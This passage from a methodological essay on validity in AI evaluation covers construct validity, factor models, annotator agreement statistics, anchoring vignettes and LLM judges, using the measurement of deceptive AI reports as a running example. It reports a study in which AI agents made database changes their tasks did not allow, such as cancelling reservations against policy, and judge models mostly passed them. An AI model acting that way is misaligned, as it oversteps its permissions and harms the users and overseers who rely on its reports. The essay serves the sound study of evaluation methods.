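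Read literally, the definition is also permissive enough to make a bathroom scale a valid test of height, since differences in height cause some of the differences in the scale's readings. Borsboom and colleagues could reply by pointing to the process by which an attribute affects the scores, which they want validation research to study. A scale responds to weight from any source, and height changes the reading only by changing the weight. Similarly, if a judge model labels every false report "deceptive", lying raises the score only because lies are usually false, and careless mistakes raise it just as much.

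Cronbach and Meehl also recommend studying the process that produces the scores. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score means something different than it would if they couldn't do the mathematics. So researchers would do some of the same studies under either account, but the causal process is what makes the test valid only under the realist one.

### Measuring a term with its own theory

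All this evidence rests on the assumption that a score can be checked against something independent of the theory behind it. Riezler's *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (2014) shows how that assumption can fail, starting with a seesaw example.

According to a simple theory of levers, a seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. A 30 kg child sitting 2 meters from the pivot should balance a 40 kg child at 1.5 meters, since both products are 60. To test the theory, we need to know the children's weights. If our only instrument is a beam balance, we can't measure them independently of the theory, because a beam balance is itself a lever. Philosophers call this the *problem of theoretical terms*. Here "weight" is the theoretical term, since every way of measuring it presupposes the theory we want to test.

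A spring scale solves the problem because it relies on a different theory. Riezler also describes a solution by the philosopher Joseph Sneed for cases where no other instrument exists. We claim only that *some* weights would make the theory true, without measuring them. With one seesaw observation, we can always find weights that fit, so the claim is almost trivial. But if the same two children also balance at 2 meters and 1 meter, no single pair of weights fits both observations, so the theory fails.

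In computational linguistics, the same circularity can arise when one theory guides both the labels and the system that predicts them. Researchers who build search engines for patents sometimes count two patents as relevant if one cites the other. They then train a system to predict relevance from other clues, such as a shared inventor. If they also gave the system the citations, it would score very well, but the score would not be evidence that it can recognize relevant patents.

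High accuracy against expert labels may not show that a classifier measures a concept if the labels and the classifier rely on the same test. For example, "Ana stopped smoking" and "Ana didn't stop smoking" both suggest that Ana used to smoke, and linguists use this negation test to identify what a sentence presupposes. If they label sentences with the test and then build it into their classifier, high accuracy shows only that they applied it consistently. A deception study would have the same flaw if its designers labeled a response "deceptive" whenever the model's written reasoning contained an admission that the answer was false, and then built a detector that searched for such admissions. The detector would score close to 100% no matter how many of the model's lies came without an admission.

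Riezler proposes getting the labels from outside the theory, in one of three ways:

- **Untrained annotators.** The researchers have to write instructions in ordinary words, so they can't rely on assumptions that only experts share.
- **A practical task.** Researchers can judge a grammar-analysis program by how much it helps people search biomedical papers, for example. When one group did this, the programs came out in a different order than on the standard test.
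- **Data that people produce for their own reasons.** Translators don't translate documents in order to confirm a theory of translation.

These methods avoid the circularity, but they don't guarantee that the labels mean what the designer intended, since untrained annotators may all share a different reading.

### The one-factor model

The usual mathematical form of the idea that a construct lies behind the scores is the one-factor model:

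$$x_{ij} = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $j$ on test $i$, and $\eta_j$ is that model's level of the construct. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the score we would expect at a level of zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the construct, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. If a test has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 10, a model at level 1.5 should score 35. If it scores 37, the error is 2. (To compare people with models in this way, the intercept and loading would have to be the same for both.)

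Nobody observes $\eta_j$, but the model makes predictions about things we can observe. Suppose we rescale the scores and the construct so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the errors are unrelated to the construct and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate like this:

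| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Test 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Researchers work backward from the correlations to the loadings. With only three tests, they can nearly always find loadings that fit, so a good fit is not much evidence. With a fourth test, the model can fail to fit. If one construct explains all the correlations, multiplying the correlation between tests 1 and 2 by the correlation between tests 3 and 4 must give the same result as pairing the tests in either of the other two ways. Here the three products, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, all equal 0.168.

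Passing this check shows that a single factor *could* explain the scores, but not what that factor is. The equation would look the same if $\eta_j$ were a tendency to lie, a tendency to make mistakes or the size of the model, so a researcher has to look at the tests to decide what to call it.

Correlations can also put bounds on how much of the variation in a score reflects a construct. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% does. The share that reflects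 creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

### Two constructs, two methods

Two tests can also correlate because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring several constructs by several methods to distinguish the influence of the construct from that of the method.

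Suppose researchers want to measure how often models lie and how often they make honest mistakes. In one method, they ask short factual questions, first neutrally and then with an incentive to answer falsely. A wrong answer to the neutral question counts as a mistake, and a right answer that becomes wrong under the incentive counts as a lie. In the other method, a judge model compares reports on coding work with the record of what happened. The table shows invented correlations across a group of models, with each score's reliability in brackets.

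| | Lies, questions | Mistakes, questions | Lies, reports | Mistakes, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, questions | (0.90) | | | |
| Mistakes, questions | 0.25 | (0.88) | | |
| Lies, reports | **0.60** | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Mistakes, reports | 0.12 | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.86) |

The correlations in bold compare two methods of measuring the same construct. They are well above zero, which is convergent evidence. They are also higher than the correlations between different constructs, whether the methods differ (0.10 and 0.12) or are the same (0.25 and 0.30), which is discriminant evidence. Lies and mistakes correlate more strongly when the method is the same, so the method influences the scores somewhat, but less than the constructs do.

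Now suppose that the judge can't tell a lie from an honest misreport.

| | Lies, questions | Mistakes, questions | Lies, reports | Mistakes, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, questions | (0.90) | | | |
| Mistakes, questions | 0.25 | (0.88) | | |
| Lies, reports | **0.20** | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Mistakes, reports | 0.12 | **0.55** | 0.80 | (0.86) |

The "lies" score from the reports is as reliable as before. But it now correlates at only 0.20 with the other measure of lying, at 0.50 with mistakes on the questions, and at 0.80 with mistakes in the reports, so it is mostly a second measure of mistakes. Researchers who used only the reports might have concluded from the 0.80 that careless models are also dishonest.

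Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of a trait correlated with the test of that same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked one another, or something equally general, more than they reflected honesty.

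### The evidence on AI benchmarks

Few developers of AI benchmarks collect evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 conference papers. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and the human reviewers chose the final 445. One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
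| Treated the phenomenon as a combination of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

These percentages are approximate. Two expert reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers using written questions, and their agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

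Bean and colleagues also explain how a benchmark can fail to measure the intended concept even when its answer key has no errors. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. The AIME, a mathematics contest that developers often use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

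In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they sorted into 11 concepts such as reasoning, bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose rankings depended on answer formatting. They then checked whether the remaining benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order.

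Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models similarly. But rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched one another, so there was little sign that reasoning and knowledge were separate constructs. Among safety benchmarks, by contrast, many pairs that shared the label "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection" had correlations that were near zero or negative.

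Desai and colleagues found that benchmark rankings depended more on the method of scoring than on the concept being tested. They compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free responses with an exact answer, and free responses scored by a judge model. In a regression, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified formats only by whether they used a judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled refusal benchmarks scored by a judge.

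They also found individual benchmarks whose names may not match what they measure. BBQ is a bias benchmark with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that we can't tell from the text. A model with a gender stereotype might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

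Weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. The Apgar score, for example, is the sum of a newborn's scores on five signs, such as pulse and breathing, even though the signs need not correlate. "Safety" may be a similar index, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. If so, a good result on one safety benchmark is weak evidence of good results on the others.

Strong correlations between tests can also mislead, because bigger models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose a chemistry test and a French test each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a researcher who runs a one-factor analysis may label their shared factor "general knowledge".

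Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard factor analysis of real leaderboard results mostly recovers model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the results better than the standard factor model, after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than an existing method based on *scaling laws*, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. This is evidence that the capabilities are more than a summary of the tests used to find them, though it doesn't settle what to call them.

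### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists call it the *jingle fallacy* to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name, and the *jangle fallacy* to assume that they measure different things because their names differ.

The two meanings of "aggressiveness" are a trap of the first kind, and AI benchmarks contain many more. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for searching benchmark questions, finds two very different tasks under "solving puzzles". In one, the model counts the objects on a desk that aren't gold, and in the other it helps a beginner with a crossword.

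Datasets can also use the same name for a concept but count different things as instances of it. *Coreference* occurs when several expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school." Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, shows that the standard datasets define coreference inconsistently and that systems rank differently from one dataset to another. Generic expressions are one difficulty. In "Parents worry. They can't help it", "they" refers back to "parents", but neither word refers to particular people.

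A definition can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a set of texts contains 80 links between expressions for particular things and 20 between generic expressions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Particular links found | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Generic links found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Score if generic links count | 76% | 88% |
| Score if they don't | 95% | 87.5% |

Neither system has changed between the last two rows. Someone who asks which is better at coreference has to say which definition they mean.

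Campbell and Fiske's paper gives a classic example of the jangle fallacy. A 1930s test of "social intelligence" included tasks such as remembering faces and recognizing moods. Three of its subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, but 0.36 with three subtests of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

BIG-Bench Hard collects difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between these two popular benchmarks, which makes one of them nearly redundant for ranking today's models but doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

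Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, provide a reason for caution. They analyzed the answers of 1,000 models to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and estimated separate abilities for science and mathematics and for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Yet a developer who needed a model for scientific work and chose the top 50 by overall score would miss about 22% of the 50 best models for that purpose, or 11 models. (Paquin and Jain also argue that MMLU mainly tests recall of facts, but their evidence for this is weaker, since the features of the questions they studied explain less than 4% of the differences in difficulty.)

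Two constructs can be different even if they are perfectly correlated. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning rise and fall together because both depend on the size of the discharge and how far away it is. A thick curtain shows that they are different, because it blocks the flash but lets most of the noise through. Developers can try a similar test on a language model by training it on facts alone and checking whether its reasoning score rises as much as its knowledge score.

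## What agreement between human annotators shows

Most teams judge the quality of human labels by how often their annotators agree. Agreement is easy to calculate because it requires only two people's labels for the same items, not an answer key. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Several acknowledged that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct, but they felt they had to reach it before outsiders would accept their data.

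### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label items at random will still agree on some of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree. $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

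*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. Suppose 1 means "deceptive".

| | Owen: deceptive | Owen: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: deceptive | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg: not deceptive | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They agree on six items, so $A_o$ is 0.6. By chance, both would say "deceptive" on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the items and "not deceptive" on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so $A_e$ is 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09. Their 60% agreement is barely better than the 56% expected by chance.

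*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.4. To find the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$, we pool all 20 labels and calculate how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The pool contains six "deceptive" labels and 14 others, so $D_e$ is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or 0.442, and alpha is 0.095.

Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with rating scales on which small disagreements should count for less than large ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people assign codes from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the codes are treated as category names. It rises to 0.849 if they are treated as quantities, because most disagreements are between neighboring codes.

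In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) note that recommended minimums for kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8. They prefer to use low agreement to find definitions that need work, rather than reject every dataset below some threshold.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong property

Suppose a designer wants to measure D3 (the system makes the statement in order to produce a false belief). The instructions say only "Mark the deceptive reports", and both annotators apply D1 (the statement is false). They label 200 reports. (The numbers are invented.)

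| Kind of report | Number | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Designer's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | 140 | No | No | No |
| Plain lie | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading truth | 10 | No | No | Yes |

Kappa and alpha are both 1. The designer reports a deception rate of 25%, but the rate of D3 is 15%. Most of the flagged reports are honest mistakes, and a third of the reports the designer cares about aren't flagged. If the designer labeled the same 200 reports, kappa between the designer and either annotator would be only 0.38.

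The kappa between the annotators can't reveal this mismatch. Hiring a third annotator who understood the designer would make the data look worse, because average agreement would fall. The other two would outvote the third on all 40 honest mistakes and misleading truths, and a manager who removes annotators for low agreement would remove the only one using the label correctly.

Thomas and colleagues give an example from education. If the instructions reduce "student engagement" to raising a hand, annotators will agree easily, and an AI system that learns from their labels will miss every student who is engaged but quiet.

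Agreement is still worth checking. When two annotators give the same report different labels, at least one of them isn't applying the designer's definition correctly, assuming the designer has one and it covers the case.

### Why annotators disagree

Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of problems with annotations, based on their interviews and a review of 132 publications. The examples here apply these sources to labels in AI evaluation.

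| Source | What goes wrong | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator overlooks the line in the log saying that the tests failed | Retrain the annotator or give feedback |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't determine the label | The rubric doesn't say whether honest mistakes count | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | The annotator sees the agent's report but not the log | Add the log or drop the item |
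| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values or assumptions | Annotators differ over whether a crude joke is harmful | State the standard in the instructions |
| Identity | The annotator belongs to the wrong group | A language model fills in a survey of human preferences | Screen the annotators |

These sources of disagreement can all produce the same low kappa, but they need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. But if annotators disagree because the rubric doesn't mention honest mistakes, new annotators will disagree in the same way.

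An option such as "can't tell from this item" helps to separate items that annotators can't judge from items that are ambiguous. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, gave 24 linguistics students both an "Ambiguous" and an "Uncertain" option when they classified the opinions and feelings in TED talks. The students still didn't reach high agreement, even after practicing with written definitions for a semester.

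Researchers can also ask annotators to label the same items again some weeks later. Annotators who often contradict their earlier labels are probably making slips. If two annotators repeat their own labels and still disagree with each other, the difference between them is stable, but it may be in their values or just in how they read the rubric. To find out which, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests having annotators record the guideline they applied to each item. An annotator who cites a clause about false statements for every honest mistake is evidently applying D1.

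Researchers rarely repeat the labeling. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported doing so. When one of their interviewees heard the idea, the response was, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### Ambiguity and vagueness

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways that instructions can fail to determine a label. *Ambiguous* instructions allow more than one interpretation, and *vague* instructions leave the boundary between labels unclear. The paper's example of ambiguity is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may know it as a slur from the Second World War.

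"Deceptive" is ambiguous between D1 and D3. It is also vague, since annotators who all mean D3 may differ over how misleading a report has to be. A designer can remove the ambiguity by choosing one definition, but the vagueness will remain until they also specify in the rubric, perhaps with examples, how much exaggeration makes a report deceptive.

Researchers usually score a model against one "gold" label per item, often the majority's choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose to count the model's label as correct if it belongs to the *valid response set*, which contains every label that is right on some reasonable reading of the instructions. If $\hat{Y}_L$ is the model's label, $\hat{Y}_R$ the gold label and $\mathcal{Y}_v$ the valid response set, the two scores are

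$$P(\hat{Y}_L = \hat{Y}_R) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\hat{Y}_L \in \mathcal{Y}_v)$$

In an invented example, a test has 100 items, and up to 20 of them have two defensible answers. A model matches the gold label on 72 of the 80 clear items and 11 of the 20 doubtful ones, so it scores 83%. If both answers are defensible on all 20, its score should be 92%. An evaluator who knows which items are doubtful can report a range from 83% to 92%. An evaluator who knows only how many are doubtful has to allow for a score as high as 100%, because all 17 mismatches might be on doubtful items.

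In a simulation, Guerdan and colleagues found that scoring against gold labels underestimates performance, and that the gap widens as the share of doubtful items rises. That much follows from the definitions, since a score can't fall when more answers count as correct. Their score is the right one for deciding whether a model gave a reasonable answer to the question as written. It is less useful to a designer who wants to count D3. If the rubric fails to exclude honest mistakes, "deceptive" is a valid response to them, and a judge model that can't recognize intent could score perfectly on those items.

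### When the reference labels change the result

Items without a clear answer can also change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. They labeled the images once alone and once with advice from an AI classifier, 28 days apart, and about half had the advice first. The researchers deliberately used an imperfect classifier, which matched the labels in the public repository that supplied the images on 35 of the 50.

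The students' accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the AI. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels and settled their differences by discussion. They put 23 of the 50 images in an uncertain grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the AI.

In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means the AI raised the odds of a correct answer. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect.

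| Reference labels | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, uncertain images excluded | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, uncertain images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, uncertain images counted as diseased | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the repository's labels give nearly the same odds ratio as the panel's (1.14), so the panel's corrections did not make the benefit disappear. Most of the benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where seeing the AI's answer raised the students' agreement with the repository by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 on the clear images. The classifier had learned from the repository's labels for other X-rays. On images that the experts couldn't classify, its answers moved students toward the repository's label, and the first analysis counted this as greater accuracy.

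The panel's labels may be no better than the repository's. Before the discussion, the three experts' kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.18 for the exact grade and 0.38 for diseased or not. There may also be a small benefit on the clear images, since a second statistical test found one (p = 0.037). Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusion depended on which of two sets of expert labels was used. A side result about personality also depended on the labels, since more extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels but not by the panel's.

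### Dividing up the variation

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the variation in labels into four components. With enough repeated labels, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to disagreement. First, some items are hard for everyone, such as the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Second, some annotators have lasting traits that affect their labels, such as a lack of medical knowledge. Third, any annotator may label differently on a bad day. The fourth component, called relational alignment, is the tendency of particular annotators to interpret items the same way as each other.

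They also let the truth itself differ between annotators. If $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of item $j$, then annotator $i$'s own interpretation is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is that annotator's stable departure from it. An annotator makes a mistake, in this sense, only by giving a label that doesn't fit their own interpretation.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each choice. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were, and accepted about 90%. The model's estimated variances show what affected the chance of acceptance.

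| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the reviewer was | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of labeler and reviewer | 0.23 |
| The labeler | 0.02 |

The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. More surprisingly, annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on others (an odds ratio of 0.68). They seem to have had interpretations that made sense to them, even where other people disagreed.

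The evidence does not fully support Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths describe these data better than a single shared truth. They say the clearest sign of individual truths would be labeler and pairing variances much larger than the item variance, but here they are much smaller. The annotators differ most in strictness, and a strict annotator may mean the same thing by "follows from" as everyone else but demand a better explanation. With only four annotators, one unusual person could also account for much of the result. The researchers also acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

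### Whether there has to be one right answer

A growing number of researchers argue that a contested label may not refer to a single thing, so combining everyone's labels into one loses information. If a Dutch reader calls "Cheesehead" derogatory and an American disagrees, neither is mistaken.

Majority voting can indeed produce labels that make no sense on anyone's definition. Suppose that 60% of annotators call an answer harmful if it could help someone do damage, and 40% do so only if someone ends up worse off. A test contains 30 answers like the earlier one about picking a lock, which could help a burglar but has hurt nobody. Three randomly chosen annotators label each answer, and the majority decides. The probability of a "harmful" label is

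$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

About 19 of the 30 answers will be labeled "harmful" and 11 won't, although all 30 are alike under both definitions. The first group of annotators would have flagged all 30 and the second group none. Keeping each annotator's labels would have revealed the two groups.

An older distinction helps to decide when to do this. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) separate *descriptive* annotation, which asks for annotators' own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply the guidelines' definition even if they disagree with it. They urge dataset creators to choose one and say which they chose.

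If a designer asks annotators for their own views and 60% consider an answer harmful, the designer can report that figure, and can extend it to the public if the annotators are a representative sample. But the designer can't call the other 40% wrong, or publish a single harm rate without saying whose view it reflects. If the designer instead gives annotators a definition to apply, the designer can treat disagreement as a sign of mistakes or of gaps in the guidelines, and can report how often a model's answers meet that definition, but not what the public considers harmful.

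When the label is "offensive", people's reactions may be what a developer wants to know about. "Deceptive" in the sense of D3 is different, because a statement's purpose doesn't depend on how annotators feel about it. Annotators may lack the evidence to determine that purpose, but then their disagreement reflects missing information rather than several correct answers. In either case, the individual labels are easy to store. Harvey and colleagues found that several researchers combined their annotators' labels despite believing that some items were genuinely ambiguous, because the next stage of the project required one label per item.

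### Fixed cases that reveal how a rater uses a scale

Annotators who mean the same thing by a label can still give different scores because they use the scale differently, with one giving a 6 out of 10 where another gives a 3. Survey researchers have the same problem. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

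The researchers had also asked everyone to rate five imaginary people on the same scale. One of them, Moses, has no clean drinking water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". In the Chinese sample, 40% rated their own influence below Moses's. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed.

These descriptions are called *anchoring vignettes*. They are the same for every respondent, so differences in how people rate them reveal differences in how people use the scale. In the simplest numerical correction, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are a rater's scores for a low and a high vignette, and $y$ is the score to correct:

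$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

Suppose two annotators rate how deceptive some reports are, from 0 to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Low anchor: knowingly exaggerates a small improvement | 2 | 5 |
| High anchor: invents test results | 6 | 9 |
| New report | 5 | 6 |
| Corrected score for the new report | 0.75 | 0.25 |

B gave the new report the higher score, but A placed it much closer to the invented test results. King and colleagues also describe a cruder method that records only whether a score is below, equal to or between the anchors. It assumes less about the scale, but it would put both annotators' scores in the same category, "between". *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* (2023) explains that the method can also give an ambiguous result, because a rater who gives the same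 score to both anchors and the item could belong in any of three categories.

Both methods assume that people rate the vignettes by the same standard as everything else they rate, and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested these assumptions on older people's ratings of their mobility and thinking in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that neither held between countries. The first assumption should be safer for annotators, because they compare one report with another rather than themselves with a stranger. Anchors also need checking when the judges are models. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges scored answers known to be right 1.59 points higher on a five-point scale than answers known to be wrong, and 3.30 points higher once they had the answer key.

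The second assumption fails if annotators mean different things by the label, and badly chosen anchors can hide this. Both anchors in the example are plain lies, so an annotator who means D1 and one who means D3 could rate them identically and still disagree about every honest mistake. A third anchor, in which an agent misreads a log and wrongly reports that all the tests passed, would show the difference, because the annotator who means D3 should give it a 0.

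## Language models as judges applying a written rubric

Few teams can afford to pay people to label every response, so people usually label a sample and a judge model labels the rest. Like annotators, judge models can agree perfectly on a property that the designer didn't mean. They may also agree for reasons unrelated to the rubric, because different models have learned from much of the same text.

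### What a judge reads and returns

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical prompt. The judge reads a question and a chatbot's answer in an Indian language, then rates the answer on four criteria. One is "helpfulness and relevance", which the prompt defines as whether the answer addresses the question directly and provides useful information. For each criterion, the judge picks Yes (2), Somewhat (1) or No (0), and it returns the numbers in a fixed format that a program can read. In a second version, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one.

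The value a judge returns doesn't always match its reasoning. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, that a response passes only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response made up entirely of follow-up questions. The model's explanation correctly stated that this response failed the first step of the criterion, but the model returned the value for "criterion met", so a program that reads only the value would record a pass.

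To validate a judge, developers usually compare its labels with people's labels on the same items and report a kappa or a correlation. Running the judge twice to see whether it repeats itself is cheaper but reveals much less. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a judge read 2,160 conversations in which an AI agent handled airline or retail requests. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

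In 11 of these conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a database change that the task didn't allow, such as canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed at least ten of them, and a stronger judge passed six. When Im added the policy document to the stronger judge's prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

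### Three kinds of agreement

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a score is likely to be right when several judges from different companies agree on it. They used 42 judges, of which 15 were existing models and 27 were versions the researchers had adapted with training or examples. The answers were in eight Indic languages. The most useful part of the study covers 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life. Three people independently rated each answer, and five of the judges rated them too, so the researchers could calculate three average correlations.

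| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, judges agree with one another about as much as people do, but a judge and a person agree much less than two people do. The judges seem to share a standard that the people don't, so their agreement with one another doesn't show that they could replace the people.

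The gap is smaller for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify. Mukherjee and colleagues call the other two rubrics subjective, which is an odd description of hallucinations, since whether an answer contains an invented fact doesn't depend on taste. But raters may not know enough to spot the invention, and the three people often disagreed about hallucinations. The comparison includes only one checkable rubric, so it is too early to say that model judges are safe to use whenever a rubric is checkable.

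The researchers also read some of the items on which judges and people differed. On health questions, the judges gave credit for medical completeness, while people gave more weight to whether the patient could afford the care, how vulnerable the patient was in dealing with institutions, and whether the answer was reassuring. Both views of what makes a health answer useful are defensible, and the prompt doesn't specify which one to apply.

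### The angle between two sets of scores

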